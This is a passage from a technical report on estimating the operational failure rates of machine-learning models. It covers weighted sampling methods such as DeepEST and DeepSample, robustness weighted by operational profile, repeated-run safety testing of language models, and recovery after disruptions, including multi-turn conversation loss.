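On each draw, photograph i comes up with probability π(i) and then contributes z(i) ÷ (N × π(i)). Multiplying the two gives z(i) ÷ N, and adding this up over the whole pool gives the share of photographs on which the model fails. The estimate is therefore correct on average as long as every failing photograph has some chance of selection. If the pool doesn't match the operational profile, the tester replaces 1 ÷ N with each photograph's probability of appearing in use.

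The selection probabilities do affect precision. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes an item-by-item counterpart of Neyman allocation, in which each item's chance of selection is proportional to the square root of its contribution to the variance. For pass-or-fail results and the estimator above, that chance is proportional to the square root of the item's probability of failure. A photograph with a 25% risk of failure should therefore be selected five times as often as one with a 1% risk. A tester who selected it 25 times as often would find more failures, but would also give the safer-looking photographs larger weights.

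### DeepEST

Earlier sampling methods for neural networks tried to imitate the data that the model would meet in use. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, objected that for an accurate model this spends nearly all the labels on inputs it gets right. Their method, DeepEST, looks for failures and corrects the estimate afterwards. It works as follows:

1. Pick the first image at random and label it.
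2. With probability 0.8, pick the next image by a rule that favours suspicious-looking ones, taking into account the images picked so far. Otherwise pick at random.
3. Estimate the total number of failures in the pool. This is the number found so far, plus 1 ÷ (the new image's chance of selection) if the new image is also a failure.
4. Repeat until the labels run out, then average the estimates from all the steps and divide by the size of the pool.

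Suppose the pool has 10,000 images and the tester has found 10 failures. If the next image had a 1-in-500 chance of selection and the model fails on it, that step's estimate is 10 + 500 = 510 failures, or 5.1%. If the model passes, the estimate is 10 failures, or 0.1%. Each step's estimate is very imprecise, but the average over many steps is much steadier.

An image can look suspicious because the model gives its chosen answer a low probability (low confidence) or because the image has high distance-based surprise. Surprise is high when the network's internal activity is unlike its activity for training images of the predicted class and similar to its activity for images of another class. Guerriero and colleagues tried confidence and surprise separately and together, with 200 labels and 30 repetitions for each of five model-dataset pairs. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in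 100 classes. The last two columns give DeepEST's mean squared error divided by that of random sampling, so a value below 1 means DeepEST's estimates were better.

| Images and model accuracy | Failures, random sampling | Failures, DeepEST with confidence | Failures, DeepEST with both | Relative error, confidence | Relative error, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 99.1% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
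| MNIST, 98.7% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, 80.7% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, 93.6% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 70.5% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

They summarise these results as finding 5 to 30 times as many failures with a precision close to that of existing methods, and often better. This summary is more favourable than the table, where the two advantages come mostly from different versions of DeepEST. With confidence alone, DeepEST found the most failures but had a larger error than random sampling in all five cases. With both guides, it had a smaller error in three cases but found only 2 to 9 times as many failures as random sampling. With 30 repetitions, chance could easily explain a ratio of errors between about one half and two, so the clear differences in error are two of the larger errors with confidence alone and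 the three smaller errors with both guides.

### DeepSample

The same three researchers later tested whether simpler methods would do as well. In *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024), they compared eight sampling methods on nine image classifiers and two models that predict a steering angle. The table shows the average number of failures among 200 labelled inputs for four of the methods, using confidence for those that need a guide.

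| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| Groups by confidence, with Neyman allocation | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| Simple unequal-probability sampling | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

The simple unequal-probability scheme picks images in proportion to 1 minus the model's confidence, then corrects the accuracy estimate with the Hansen-Hurwitz formula. On MNIST it found almost five times as many failures as random sampling, and its estimates were about as accurate. DeepEST found 11 more failures than the simple scheme, but its estimates were significantly worse. A tester who wants both a list of failures and an accuracy estimate therefore has little reason to prefer DeepEST, which is more complicated.

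On CIFAR-100, with confidence as the guide, the simple scheme gave significantly worse estimates than random sampling and the group-based methods. More labels didn't reliably reduce its error. For one CIFAR-100 model, the error was smaller with 50 labels than with 800.

Guerriero and colleagues recommend choosing a method according to the aim. Sampling from groups with Neyman allocation was among the three best methods for precise estimates in 22 of their 24 comparisons. The simple unequal-probability scheme was among the three best for balancing precision with finding failures in 23 of the 24.

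### How confident mistakes upset the weights

The trouble on CIFAR-100 probably comes from images on which the model is confident and wrong. Suppose the tester picks images in proportion to 1 minus confidence, which averages 5% over the pool. An image with a confidence of 50% is then ten times as likely to be picked as under uniform sampling, so a failure on it counts as 0.1 of a failure. A failure at 99.5% confidence counts as 10, and one at 99.95% as 100. With 200 labels, these three failures would add 0.05, 5 and 50 percentage points to the estimated failure rate.

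The estimate is still correct on average over many samples, but that is little help to a tester who has only one. Most samples will contain none of the confident failures and give a figure somewhat too low, while an occasional sample will contain one and give a figure far too high.

Both sets of experiments fit this explanation. In the 2021 study, the digit reader rarely failed when its confidence was above 70%, whereas the CIFAR-100 model often failed even at high confidence. *DeepSample* tested a two-stage method that first picked a group of images by their suspiciousness and then picked an image at random from that group. This method produced sudden spikes whenever it found a failure on an image that had looked safe. Its typical error was sometimes no worse than other methods', but a few runs were very far off.

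Wrong labels have the same effect. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used a language model to choose which texts to label, and typically reduced the error by 25% to 50% compared with random choice. On one set of film reviews, however, the method failed badly when a large and capable model guided the choice. Of the 45 reviews on which the tested model seemed most badly wrong, 75% had the wrong label. On those, the model had been confidently right, but the test recorded a failure with a large weight. The problem disappeared when the researchers removed the 136 worst-scoring reviews.

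One way to keep the weights small is to make a fifth of the draws purely at random, as DeepEST does. Every image then has at least a fifth of the chance of being drawn that it would have in a random sample, so no weight exceeds 5. A single image with a weight of 5 still adds 2.5 percentage points to an estimate from 200 labels, which may partly explain why DeepEST's estimates were less precise.

Grouping is usually safer because every photograph in a group gets the same weight. With 200 labels reserved for fog, the largest weight is 1.4, so an unexpected failure in clear weather adds only 0.14 points to the carmaker's estimate. Liu and colleagues found evidence that grouping is safer when they tested language models that write out their answers. Individual weights like those Berrada and colleagues used did no better than random sampling, even after Liu's team improved the measure of uncertainty.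 Liu's team concluded that the weights were the problem and switched to groups.

A tester can also estimate the error from a single run. Berrada and colleagues do this with a bootstrap, drawing many new samples from the weighted results they already have and measuring how much the estimate varies. With at least 100 labels, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error about 94% of the time in most runs. Resampling only reuses existing results, so it can't reveal a confident mistake that the sample missed.

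### What happens without the correction

In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 methods for choosing test inputs in 1,640 scenarios. They tested the methods on handwritten digits, film reviews, Android apps and road images, both in their original form and mixed with altered or unfamiliar data. Each method picked 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs. They judged the chosen inputs by how many failures they exposed, how closely the model's accuracy on them matched its accuracy on the whole set, and how much retraining on them improved the model.

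In classification, picking the inputs with the highest distance-based surprise exposed 105 failures on average, far more than any other method, but accuracy on those inputs differed from the true accuracy by 73 percentage points. Random selection had the smallest error, at 2 points.

The method that exposed the most failures did not always expose the most varied ones. Zhang and colleagues grouped similar failures into clusters and treated each cluster as one underlying fault. For one model that classified film reviews, selecting tests by surprise exposed 123 failures in 2 clusters, while a method that selected partly at random exposed about 35 failures in 7 or 8 clusters. A developer who wants to know the different ways a model fails might well prefer the second set.

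Retraining on the inputs picked by the best failure finder did not help either. The classifiers' accuracy on the remaining inputs fell by 0.3 points on average, and by 23 and 28 points for two sets of newer Android apps, where almost every selected app was a failure. Training almost entirely on failures can make a model worse at what it already did well. The best method in classification, which picks inputs that activate as many different parts of the network as possible, gained 4.4 points. Across all the classification and steering settings, random selection gained 4.0 points, close to the best method's 4.5. Large gains came mainly where attacks had altered half of the inputs.

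Zhang and colleagues also conclude that DeepEST gives a "very inaccurate estimation" in classification, with an error of 22.7 points. This conclusion doesn't hold for DeepEST as designed. They calculate estimated accuracy directly from the selected inputs and don't mention DeepEST's correcting estimator, and their published figures match that calculation. For a digit reader with a true accuracy of 98.68%, DeepEST exposed 34.75 failures in an average of 125 inputs, a raw failure rate of 27.8%. The true rate was 1.3%, so the raw rate is off by about 26.5 points, close to the reported error of 26.35.

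The 2021 experiments included a digit reader of the same type, with the same accuracy. In theory, an estimate of its accuracy from a random sample of 200 images would typically be off by 0.8 points. Given that figure and the relative errors in those experiments, DeepEST's corrected estimate would be off by about 1 point with confidence as the guide, and by less with both guides.

The results for steering models are consistent with this. DeepEST exposed 38.9 failures on average and random selection 38.3, so there was almost no excess of failures to correct for, and DeepEST's raw accuracy was off by only 2 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that DeepEST did badly in classification because it picks too many failures, which is the bias the estimator is meant to correct.

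Their other conclusions are sounder. Cross-entropy sampling, an earlier method that tries to imitate operational data, is meant to be used with raw accuracy, and it was off by 5.1 points on average, compared with 1.9 for random selection. *DeepSample*, which did apply the correction, also found DeepEST's estimates less precise than those of most competing methods. But this imprecision shrinks as the number of labels grows, whereas the 23-point error comes from leaving out the correction.

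### When reweighting fails

Reweighting can't correct the estimate if the tester assumes the wrong frequencies. If fog makes up 3% of driving instead of the assumed 1%, and clear weather makes up correspondingly less, the road-sign reader's true failure rate is 2.53%, but the stratified estimate will still centre on 1.75%. The gap of 0.78 percentage points is twice the standard error of the best-balanced division above.

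Reweighting also fails for inputs that had no chance of selection. If the carmaker tested no foggy photographs, no weighting could show how well the model reads signs in fog. Even knowing that fog makes up 1% of driving, the carmaker could only say that the overall rate lies between 1.35%, if the model reads every foggy sign, and 2.35%, if it reads none. The surprise method in Zhang and colleagues' study has this problem on a larger scale. It always takes the highest-scoring inputs, so the others have no chance of selection, and no estimator can correct its 73-point error.

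Hand-picked photographs have the same problem. If a tester searched the archive for the foggiest scenes, or chose foggy scenes on which the model was unsure, the failure rate on them is not the failure rate in fog, so multiplying it by fog's share of driving doesn't give fog's contribution to the overall failure rate. The tester can still use these photographs to find and repair failures, but has to leave them out of the estimate. The same goes for staged scenes and photographs with artificial fog, unless there is good evidence that the model fails on them as often as on real ones.

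Extreme weights are harder to notice, because the estimate is still correct on average. The tester can check for them by listing the results that contribute most to the estimate. If one failure supplies half of the total, the tester should first check its label and then test more inputs like it. Capping the large weights would make the estimate steadier but too low, since the capped results are all failures. These checks require the tester to record each input's chance of selection when picking it, because that chance is very hard to reconstruct later.

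## Weighting robustness by how often inputs occur

The stratified estimate combines failure rates from a few broad conditions, and every test needs its own label. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, narrow the conditions until each contains only near-copies of one input. These share the same right answer, so one label covers thousands of tests. The failure rate within each condition measures robustness there. Weighting these rates by how often such inputs occur in use gives an estimate of the operational failure rate.

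### The four steps

Zhao and colleagues explain the method with a puzzle set by Siemens Mobility. A model sorts points in a unit square into two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The tester has to put an upper limit on the chance that the model misclassifies the next point.

1. Cut the square into cells so small that no cell should contain points of both classes. Judging by the distances between points with different labels, Zhao and colleagues chose cells with sides of 0.004, which makes 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
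2. Estimate the chance that an input falls in each cell. A statistical program spreads every recorded point over its surroundings and adds up the results, so even a cell with no recorded points gets a small share.
3. Run the model on random points inside each cell and count the wrong answers.
4. Multiply each cell's share by its failure rate, and add up the products.

This is the same sum of P(c) × r(c) as for clear weather, night rain and fog, with a cell in place of each condition. Both P(c) and r(c) are estimates. If V stands for the squared standard error of an estimate, the squared standard error of the total is

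sum over all cells c of [r(c)² × V(P(c)) + P(c)² × V(r(c)) + V(P(c)) × V(r(c))]

Adding 1.96 standard errors to the total gives a 97.5% upper limit.

Suppose the road-sign reader's input space had only four cells, and the tester tried 1,000 small random changes in each. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Cell | Share of use | Failure rate in the cell | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, sign seen head-on | 60% ± 2 | 0% | 0 |
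| Clear weather, sign seen from the side | 30% ± 2 | 3% ± 0.5 | 0.90 points |
| Night rain | 9% ± 1 | 5% ± 0.7 | 0.45 points |
| Fog | 1% ± 0.3 | 40% ± 1.5 | 0.40 points |

The total is 1.75%, with a standard error of 0.23 points and an upper limit of about 2.2%. A plain average of the four failure rates would be 12%, because it treats fog as a quarter of all driving.

The formula also shows what to measure next. In fog, 98% of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how common fog is, so better weather records would help far more than additional test images. For signs seen from the side, 88% of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the failure rate precisely, so more tests would help.

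The upper limit leaves out uncertainty about the head-on cell. That cell had no failures in 1,000 tests, so its estimated standard error is zero and the formula counts its failure rate as exactly zero. But 1,000 tests without a failure only support an upper limit of 0.3% on the cell's failure rate. Since the cell makes up 60% of driving, it could add up to 0.18 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

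### Results on points and images

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on the Siemens points, two artificial sets of points and two image collections. Test error is the share of inputs in an ordinary test set that a model gets wrong.

| Data | Cells tested | Test error | Average cell failure rate, unweighted | Weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
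| Artificial points, sparse | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Artificial points, dense | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST digits | 170,000 | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 23,000 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

The profile explains the difference between the last two columns. In the Siemens puzzle, the model makes most of its mistakes near the border between the classes, in the middle of the square, where most points also fall, so weighting raises the figure. On MNIST, weighting lowers the figure by almost two thirds, which means the more common kinds of digit are also more robust. The CIFAR-10 profile is nearly flat, so weighting changes little.

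The gap between the weighted figure and the test error is harder to accept. The method assumes that the data follow the operational profile. If they do, the test error also estimates the operational failure rate, and the two figures should roughly agree. For the Siemens points they differ by a factor of almost four. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low cell failure rates to the model's robustness, but the way they label empty cells probably explains much of the gap.

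Zhao and colleagues take the correct answer for each cell from the labelled points inside it. If the labels conflict, they cautiously count the whole cell as a failure. If the cell has no labelled points, they count the model's most frequent answer there as correct, so a model that is wrong everywhere in the cell would get a failure rate of zero. This is consistent with their results, in which the test error is about ten times the weighted figure for the sparse points, where more cells are likely to have no labelled points, but only one and a half times for the dense ones. They acknowledge that using the most frequent answer assumes the model beats random guessing in every cell, and that people would need to label regions where it fails badly.

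On images, the weighted estimate (23.4%) is higher than the test error (8.5%), for a different reason. Zhao and colleagues assume that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, so their estimate describes use in which each photograph has had its pixels randomly changed. Ordinary test photographs already contain noise from their cameras. Unless cameras in service are much noisier, the test error seems the better guide to the failure rate in use, and the weighted estimate is better read as a measure of robustness.

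The upper limits don't reflect any of this. For the Siemens points, the estimate is 0.4891% and the published 97.5% limit is 0.4899%, far below the test error of 1.8%. (These limits only follow if the column headed "variance" contains standard errors. If it really contained variances, the limit would be 0.88%, still only half the test error.)

The limits are narrow partly because Zhao and colleagues assume that all the estimates are independent. Independent errors mostly cancel, so the relative error of a sum over 62,500 equal cells would be 250 times smaller than that of a single cell. But the program that estimates the shares spreads each point over about 0.2, or 50 cells, so when one share is too low, thousands of neighbouring shares are too low as well. Zhao and colleagues say that they adopted the assumption largely to keep the mathematics manageable and that it is hard to justify in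 practice.

The rule that each cell has one right answer seems safer, at least for images. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which the safe distance was three to seven times the size of the changes that robustness researchers usually make. But the estimate of that distance is based on the closest pair of inputs with different labels, so new data can only shrink it, and a single mislabelled duplicate would reduce it to zero. Testers would have to keep checking the estimate and redraw the cells if it changed much.

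### What happens to rare inputs

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values that describe an input, so nobody could test every cell for photographs. Zhao and colleagues compressed each image into 8 or 16 numbers, divided that smaller space into cells and tested only the most frequent ones. At the speeds they report, this took about 20 hours of computing for MNIST and 43 for CIFAR-10.

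They suggest two options for the untested cells once the tested ones cover, say, 99% of use. The tester can assume that the model always fails in the untested cells, or that it does as well there as in the tested ones. With a 99% cut-off, the carmaker would leave out fog, and its estimate would be 2.35% under the first assumption and 1.36% under the second.

The cautious option accounts for what the tester doesn't know, but using it to show that a reliable model's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 would require testing cells that cover more than 99.99% of use. The optimistic option ignores the problem that resilience testing is meant to find, since performance is most likely to differ on rare inputs. The published results give the number of cells tested on images but not the share of use they cover, so it is hard to tell how much the choice between these options affects the 3.7% and the 23.4%.

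Without results for the foggy cells, the carmaker also can't recalculate the total for the foggy coast. It could avoid this by choosing most cells by frequency and reserving the rest for rare conditions that it named beforehand, as with the labels for fog.

### The safety-argument version

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, built the estimate into a safety case, a structured argument that a whole machine is acceptably safe. One of their examples is an underwater robot that inspects pipelines. They start with harms such as a collision, trace each back through the robot's parts and derive a limit on how often the image classifier may fail. They then use the cell-based estimate as evidence that the classifier meets the limit. They would base the overall safety target on the record of human divers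 and remote operators, though they warn that little such data may exist.

They also changed how the method deals with images. Instead of the most frequent cells, they draw k images at random from the dataset, test small random changes around each and take a weighted average:

estimated failure rate = sum of w(i) × r(i) ÷ sum of w(i)

The weight w(i) is the estimated density of use around image i. Rare images now have a chance of selection, which is an improvement. But the method assumes that the dataset follows the operational profile, so common images are already drawn more often, and weighting them by density counts their frequency twice.

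If the carmaker drew photographs in the proportions 90%, 9% and 1% and then also weighted them by 90, 9 and 1, fog would count for about 0.01% of the total instead of 1%. The estimate would be 1.04% instead of 1.75%.

Dong and colleagues compared ordinary models with models that had gone through adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the model.

| Model | Test error | Estimated failure rate |
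|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |

The MNIST estimates look much too low. The sample of 70,000 images was as large as the entire collection, so it seems to have included the 60,000 used to train the model. Even so, the ordinary model misreads about 0.8% of those 70,000 images when they are unaltered, which is 16 times the estimate. The weights must have gone almost entirely to easy digits, as one would expect if frequency is counted twice.

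On CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but cut the estimated failure rate by more than two thirds. Whether the adversarially trained model is more reliable in use depends on whether the images it receives contain the random changes that Dong and colleagues added. Their experiment doesn't establish this.

The result was clearer in a trial with a small wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training reduced the robot's average precision, a standard accuracy score for finding objects in images, from 0.99 to 0.80 overall and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. This time the estimated reliability also fell. A tester who had measured only robustness to altered images might have preferred the retrained model.

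The new version reports only the uncertainty from drawing a limited number of images, and treats the errors in w(i) and r(i) as negligible. Dong and colleagues argue that this is acceptable when the estimates are reliable and the sample is much smaller than the dataset. The MNIST sample didn't meet the second condition.

### Replacing fixed assumptions with ranges

Later work has relaxed several of the assumptions, mostly one at a time. Tunctürk and colleagues replace exact shares of use with ranges. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues no longer assume that related tasks are fully independent, so a language model's results in Python also inform the estimate for C++, while law and coding remain independent.

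In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that all inputs within a cell are equally likely. For example, camera noise is often stronger in dark parts of an image, and motion blur depends on speed. Their method considers a set of possible distributions and reports the failure rate under the least favourable one.

Suppose a model fails on 1% of the possible small changes to a photograph, all of them involving dark patches. If every change is equally likely, the failure rate is 1%. If changes with dark patches could be up to ten times as common, the highest possible failure rate is 10%. If any distribution is possible, the failing changes could be the only ones that occur, and the highest possible rate is 100%. Wang and colleagues prove in general that their estimate lies between the ordinary average and the worst case, and that it equals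 the worst case if the set of distributions is unrestricted. The tester therefore still has to justify the choice of set, as the parties to a contract have to justify the profiles in a shift limit.

On three image datasets, the method gave lower robustness estimates than the distributions researchers commonly assume. It searches one flexible family of distributions for an unfavourable one, and could miss a worse one. The estimate is therefore more cautious than one based on a fixed distribution, but it is not a guaranteed minimum.

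### Repeated runs of one prompt

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, and a deployed model's answers may vary even at a temperature of zero. Each prompt therefore has its own failure rate, as a cell does.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, measured such rates for GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. The 90 test prompts came from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, with five from each of 18 risk categories such as fraud and privacy violations. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, judged the answers. Answers counted as failures if they were harmful or incoherent, or if they did not explicitly refuse a harmful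 request.

In a conventional test with three runs per prompt at temperature 0, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS 0.989. With 100 runs, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that testing each prompt only a few times can hide large differences in reliability.

However, the number of runs can't explain this result. Averaging three runs gives a less precise score than averaging 100, but not a systematically better one. The benchmark gives half a point for an answer that is harmless but not an explicit refusal. On that scale, the answers from the 100 runs would have scored about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. Chance would rarely move Gemma's three-run score by more than about 0.03, so some other difference between the two tests, perhaps in the judging, must account for most of the gap.

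The results also depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Most of Gemma's failures were missing refusals (14.1% of answers), while most of GPT-OSS's were gibberish (6.1%). Gemma failed 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS when all failures counted, 4.2 times as often when only harmful answers counted, and 11 times as often when missing refusals counted but gibberish didn't.

Repeated runs help find prompts that fail only occasionally. A prompt that fails one time in 20 has an 86% chance of passing three runs, but less than a 1% chance of passing 100. For estimating an overall failure rate, new prompts usually help more than extra runs. If each prompt either always failed or never did, 9,000 answers to 90 prompts would contain no more information than 90 answers, and the standard error of Gemma's 19.5% would be about 4 percentage points. The standard error would fall to 0.4 points if all 9,000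 answers were independent tests. The actual figure is somewhere between the two, and Broadwater treats independence as an approximation.

Raising the temperature, the "stress" in the method's name, didn't reliably produce more failures. The failure rate hardly changed for three of the models, and for GPT-OSS it fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8.

Broadwater also multiplies the failure rates by the number of queries, and gets about 19,500 expected failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma. That would be right only for a service whose users sent nothing but prompts like these, in equal numbers from all 18 categories. If one query in 1,000 were of this kind, the expected number would be about 20, plus any failures on ordinary requests. Broadwater says that the estimates depend on the operational profile, but doesn't supply one.

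### Local probabilistic robustness

People also phrase the same request in many ways. Zhao proposes adding this variation to the operational profile as a separate layer, called local probabilistic robustness. In simplified form,

operational failure rate = sum over all tasks d of P(d) × [sum over all wordings x of K(x given d) × F(x)]

P(d) is how often users bring task d, K(x given d) is how often they put it in the form x, and F(x) is now the share of runs in which the model fails. The part in square brackets corresponds to a cell's failure rate.

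Suppose customers who dispute a late fee write a short, clear message 70% of the time, a long, confused one 25% of the time, and paste in an old email thread the remaining 5%. If the model fails on 1% of the short messages, 4% of the long ones and 20% of the pasted threads, its failure rate for the task is 2.7%. A tester who tried only short messages would report 1%.

The difficulty lies in K. A small enough change to an image keeps the right answer the same, but no change to text is small enough to be safe, since adding "not" can reverse a request. Zhao warns that two prompts with similar numerical representations may not ask for the same thing. The frequencies also have to come from real users. Zhao suggests studying how people edit their prompts, collecting natural alternatives and asking people to phrase a task themselves. A program can write 50 varied paraphrases, but they don't show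 how often people use each phrasing. Where the frequencies remain uncertain, Zhao would use the least favourable of several plausible distributions, as Wang and colleagues do.

Zhao also warns against counting the same variation twice. If the carmaker's support team tests a model on a random sample of real customer messages, the sample already contains confused messages and pasted threads in the right proportions, so its failure rate needs no further correction for wording. The extra layer is for test sets that contain one tidy prompt per task, or for finding which wordings cause the failures.

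The proposal covers customers but not attackers, who would pick whichever wording works. Zhao calls it a research agenda, says that nobody has validated the linked framework as a whole, and uses invented numbers for the customer-support example. As a test, Zhao suggests fitting competing models of wording to some of the records from real use and seeing which best predicts the failures in the rest.

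## Testing recovery after a disruption

The previous sections calculate failure rates as if earlier inputs had no effect on how a model handles later ones. That is accurate for a model that reads single photographs, since once the heater has cleared the ice from the lens, the model can read the next sign as easily as it could before the ice formed. Recovery, the narrower sense of resilience, matters most when a model's next output depends on its earlier ones, because an error can then continue after its cause is gone.

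Suppose the carmaker's system displays the last speed limit it read until it reads another. If ice on the lens makes it read a 50 as an 80, the display will still show 80 after the ice has cleared, perhaps for several kilometres. Language models are especially prone to such lasting errors, because everything a model writes in a conversation becomes part of its input for the next reply.

### The resilience curve

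A resilience curve plots performance over time through a disruption. Let P(t) be the share of signs the model reads correctly at time t, and R(t) the share it would have read if nothing had gone wrong. Testers can take three measures from the curve:

- depth of the drop = the largest value of R(t) − P(t)
- recovery time = the time from the removal of the cause until P(t) is back within an agreed margin of R(t)
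- area lost = R(t) − P(t), added up over the whole period

Definitions of recovery vary, so a requirement has to state the one it uses. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, measures recovery time from the lowest point of the curve, and the area between the curve and the level before the disruption. If night fell while the lens was icy, that method would attribute errors caused by the dark to the ice. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) instead compares performance with that of an undisturbed case, as R(t) does here.

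Suppose the model normally reads 98% of signs, and ice cuts this to 8% for ten minutes. The heater then clears the lens, and performance climbs steadily back to 98% over two minutes while the camera refocuses. The depth is 90 percentage points and the recovery time is two minutes, which would break a contract that allowed 60 seconds. The area lost is 90 × 10 + ½ × 90 × 2 = 990 point-minutes. If the car passes one sign a minute, it misreads about 9.9 more signs because of the ice.

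The area alone isn't enough, because a 9-point drop lasting 110 minutes would make the system miss as many signs as ten minutes of missing nearly all of them. A driver might not notice the smaller, longer drop but would certainly notice the ten-minute failure.

### How often disruptions occur

*Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) cautions that conclusions from a single curve apply only to the event it records. To estimate the total loss, the tester also needs to know how often each kind of disruption occurs:

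expected loss per year = sum over all kinds k of (number per year of k) × (average area lost to k)

In this invented example, glare at a tunnel exit lowers the model's score by 30 points for one minute, and the car again passes one sign a minute.

| Disruption | Area lost each time | Times a year, mild region | Extra misread signs, mild region | Times a year, cold region | Extra misread signs, cold region |
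|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 30 point-minutes | 400 | 120 | 100 | 30 |
| Ice | 990 point-minutes | 3 | 30 | 40 | 396 |

Each icing causes 33 times as much loss as each glare. Over a year, though, glare causes four times as much loss as ice in the mild region, while ice causes 13 times as much as glare in the cold region. The curves are the same in both regions, so a carmaker with only the curves would work on ice first, which would be a mistake in the mild region.

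The average for each kind of disruption has to reflect its range of severity, from a thin film of ice to a thick crust. The sum also assumes that disruptions don't overlap. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) notes that the usual picture of a disruption and its aftermath makes the same simplification. Low sun on a half-frozen lens could reduce performance by more than the separate effects of the two problems added together, and would need its own test.

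### Running a recovery test

In a recovery test, the tester injects a fault on purpose, as follows:

1. Run the model undisturbed and record its normal performance.
2. Start the same task again and inject the fault at a chosen point.
3. Remove the fault and note the time.
4. Keep measuring until performance returns to normal or stops improving.
5. Compare the result with an undisturbed run over the same period.

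Language models vary from run to run, so comparing one clean run with one faulted run proves little. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes 8 to 13 clean runs and 15 to 25 faulted runs for each of 218 tasks. In each faulted run, the researchers kept a single number inside the model corrupted from start to finish, so they measured how well models tolerate a lasting fault. To measure recovery, they would also have had to repair the number partway through.

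Ordinary test sets can't show lingering effects, because the tester clears the model's memory before each question. This helps keep the results independent, as the usual confidence limits require. Suppose a chatbot answers wrongly 2% of the time after a right answer and 50% of the time after a wrong one. A test with a reset before every question would give a failure rate of 2%, but in a long conversation the rate would settle at 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.50), or 3.8%.

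The tester should reset the model between conversations but not within them, and count each conversation as one test. Zhao advises recording where conversations begin and end, the order of messages, and the reset policy.

### Conversations that go wrong

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested whether language models recover from a poor start. They split 600 complete instructions into small pieces, covering six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The experiment covered 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations.

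Scores averaged 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. Models given all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the text was not the cause. The models' best runs got only moderately worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled.

The missing information works like a temporary fault, because after the last piece arrives the model has everything it needs. For two models and four of the tasks, Laban and colleagues also tried restating the whole instruction at the end:

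| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini, average score | GPT-4o, average score |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then all restated | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Restating the complete instruction recovered about half of the loss. The remaining loss of 14 to 18 points is the clearest sign of a lingering effect, since the model had just read the full instruction and the main difference from the first case was the earlier conversation. Because models partly recovered, the paper's summary that they "get lost and do not recover" is a little too strong. The paper advises users to gather all their requirements into one message and start a new conversation, which amounts to a reset.

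Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onward, the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Training also seems to reduce the loss. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) taught small models to imitate their own answers to complete instructions, and these models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

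Models score lower when they receive an instruction in pieces, and Laban and colleagues attribute this drop partly to models relying too heavily on their own earlier answers. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this explanation by replacing all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and having it write the final answer again. Across five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7, which recovered about a seventh of the points lost.

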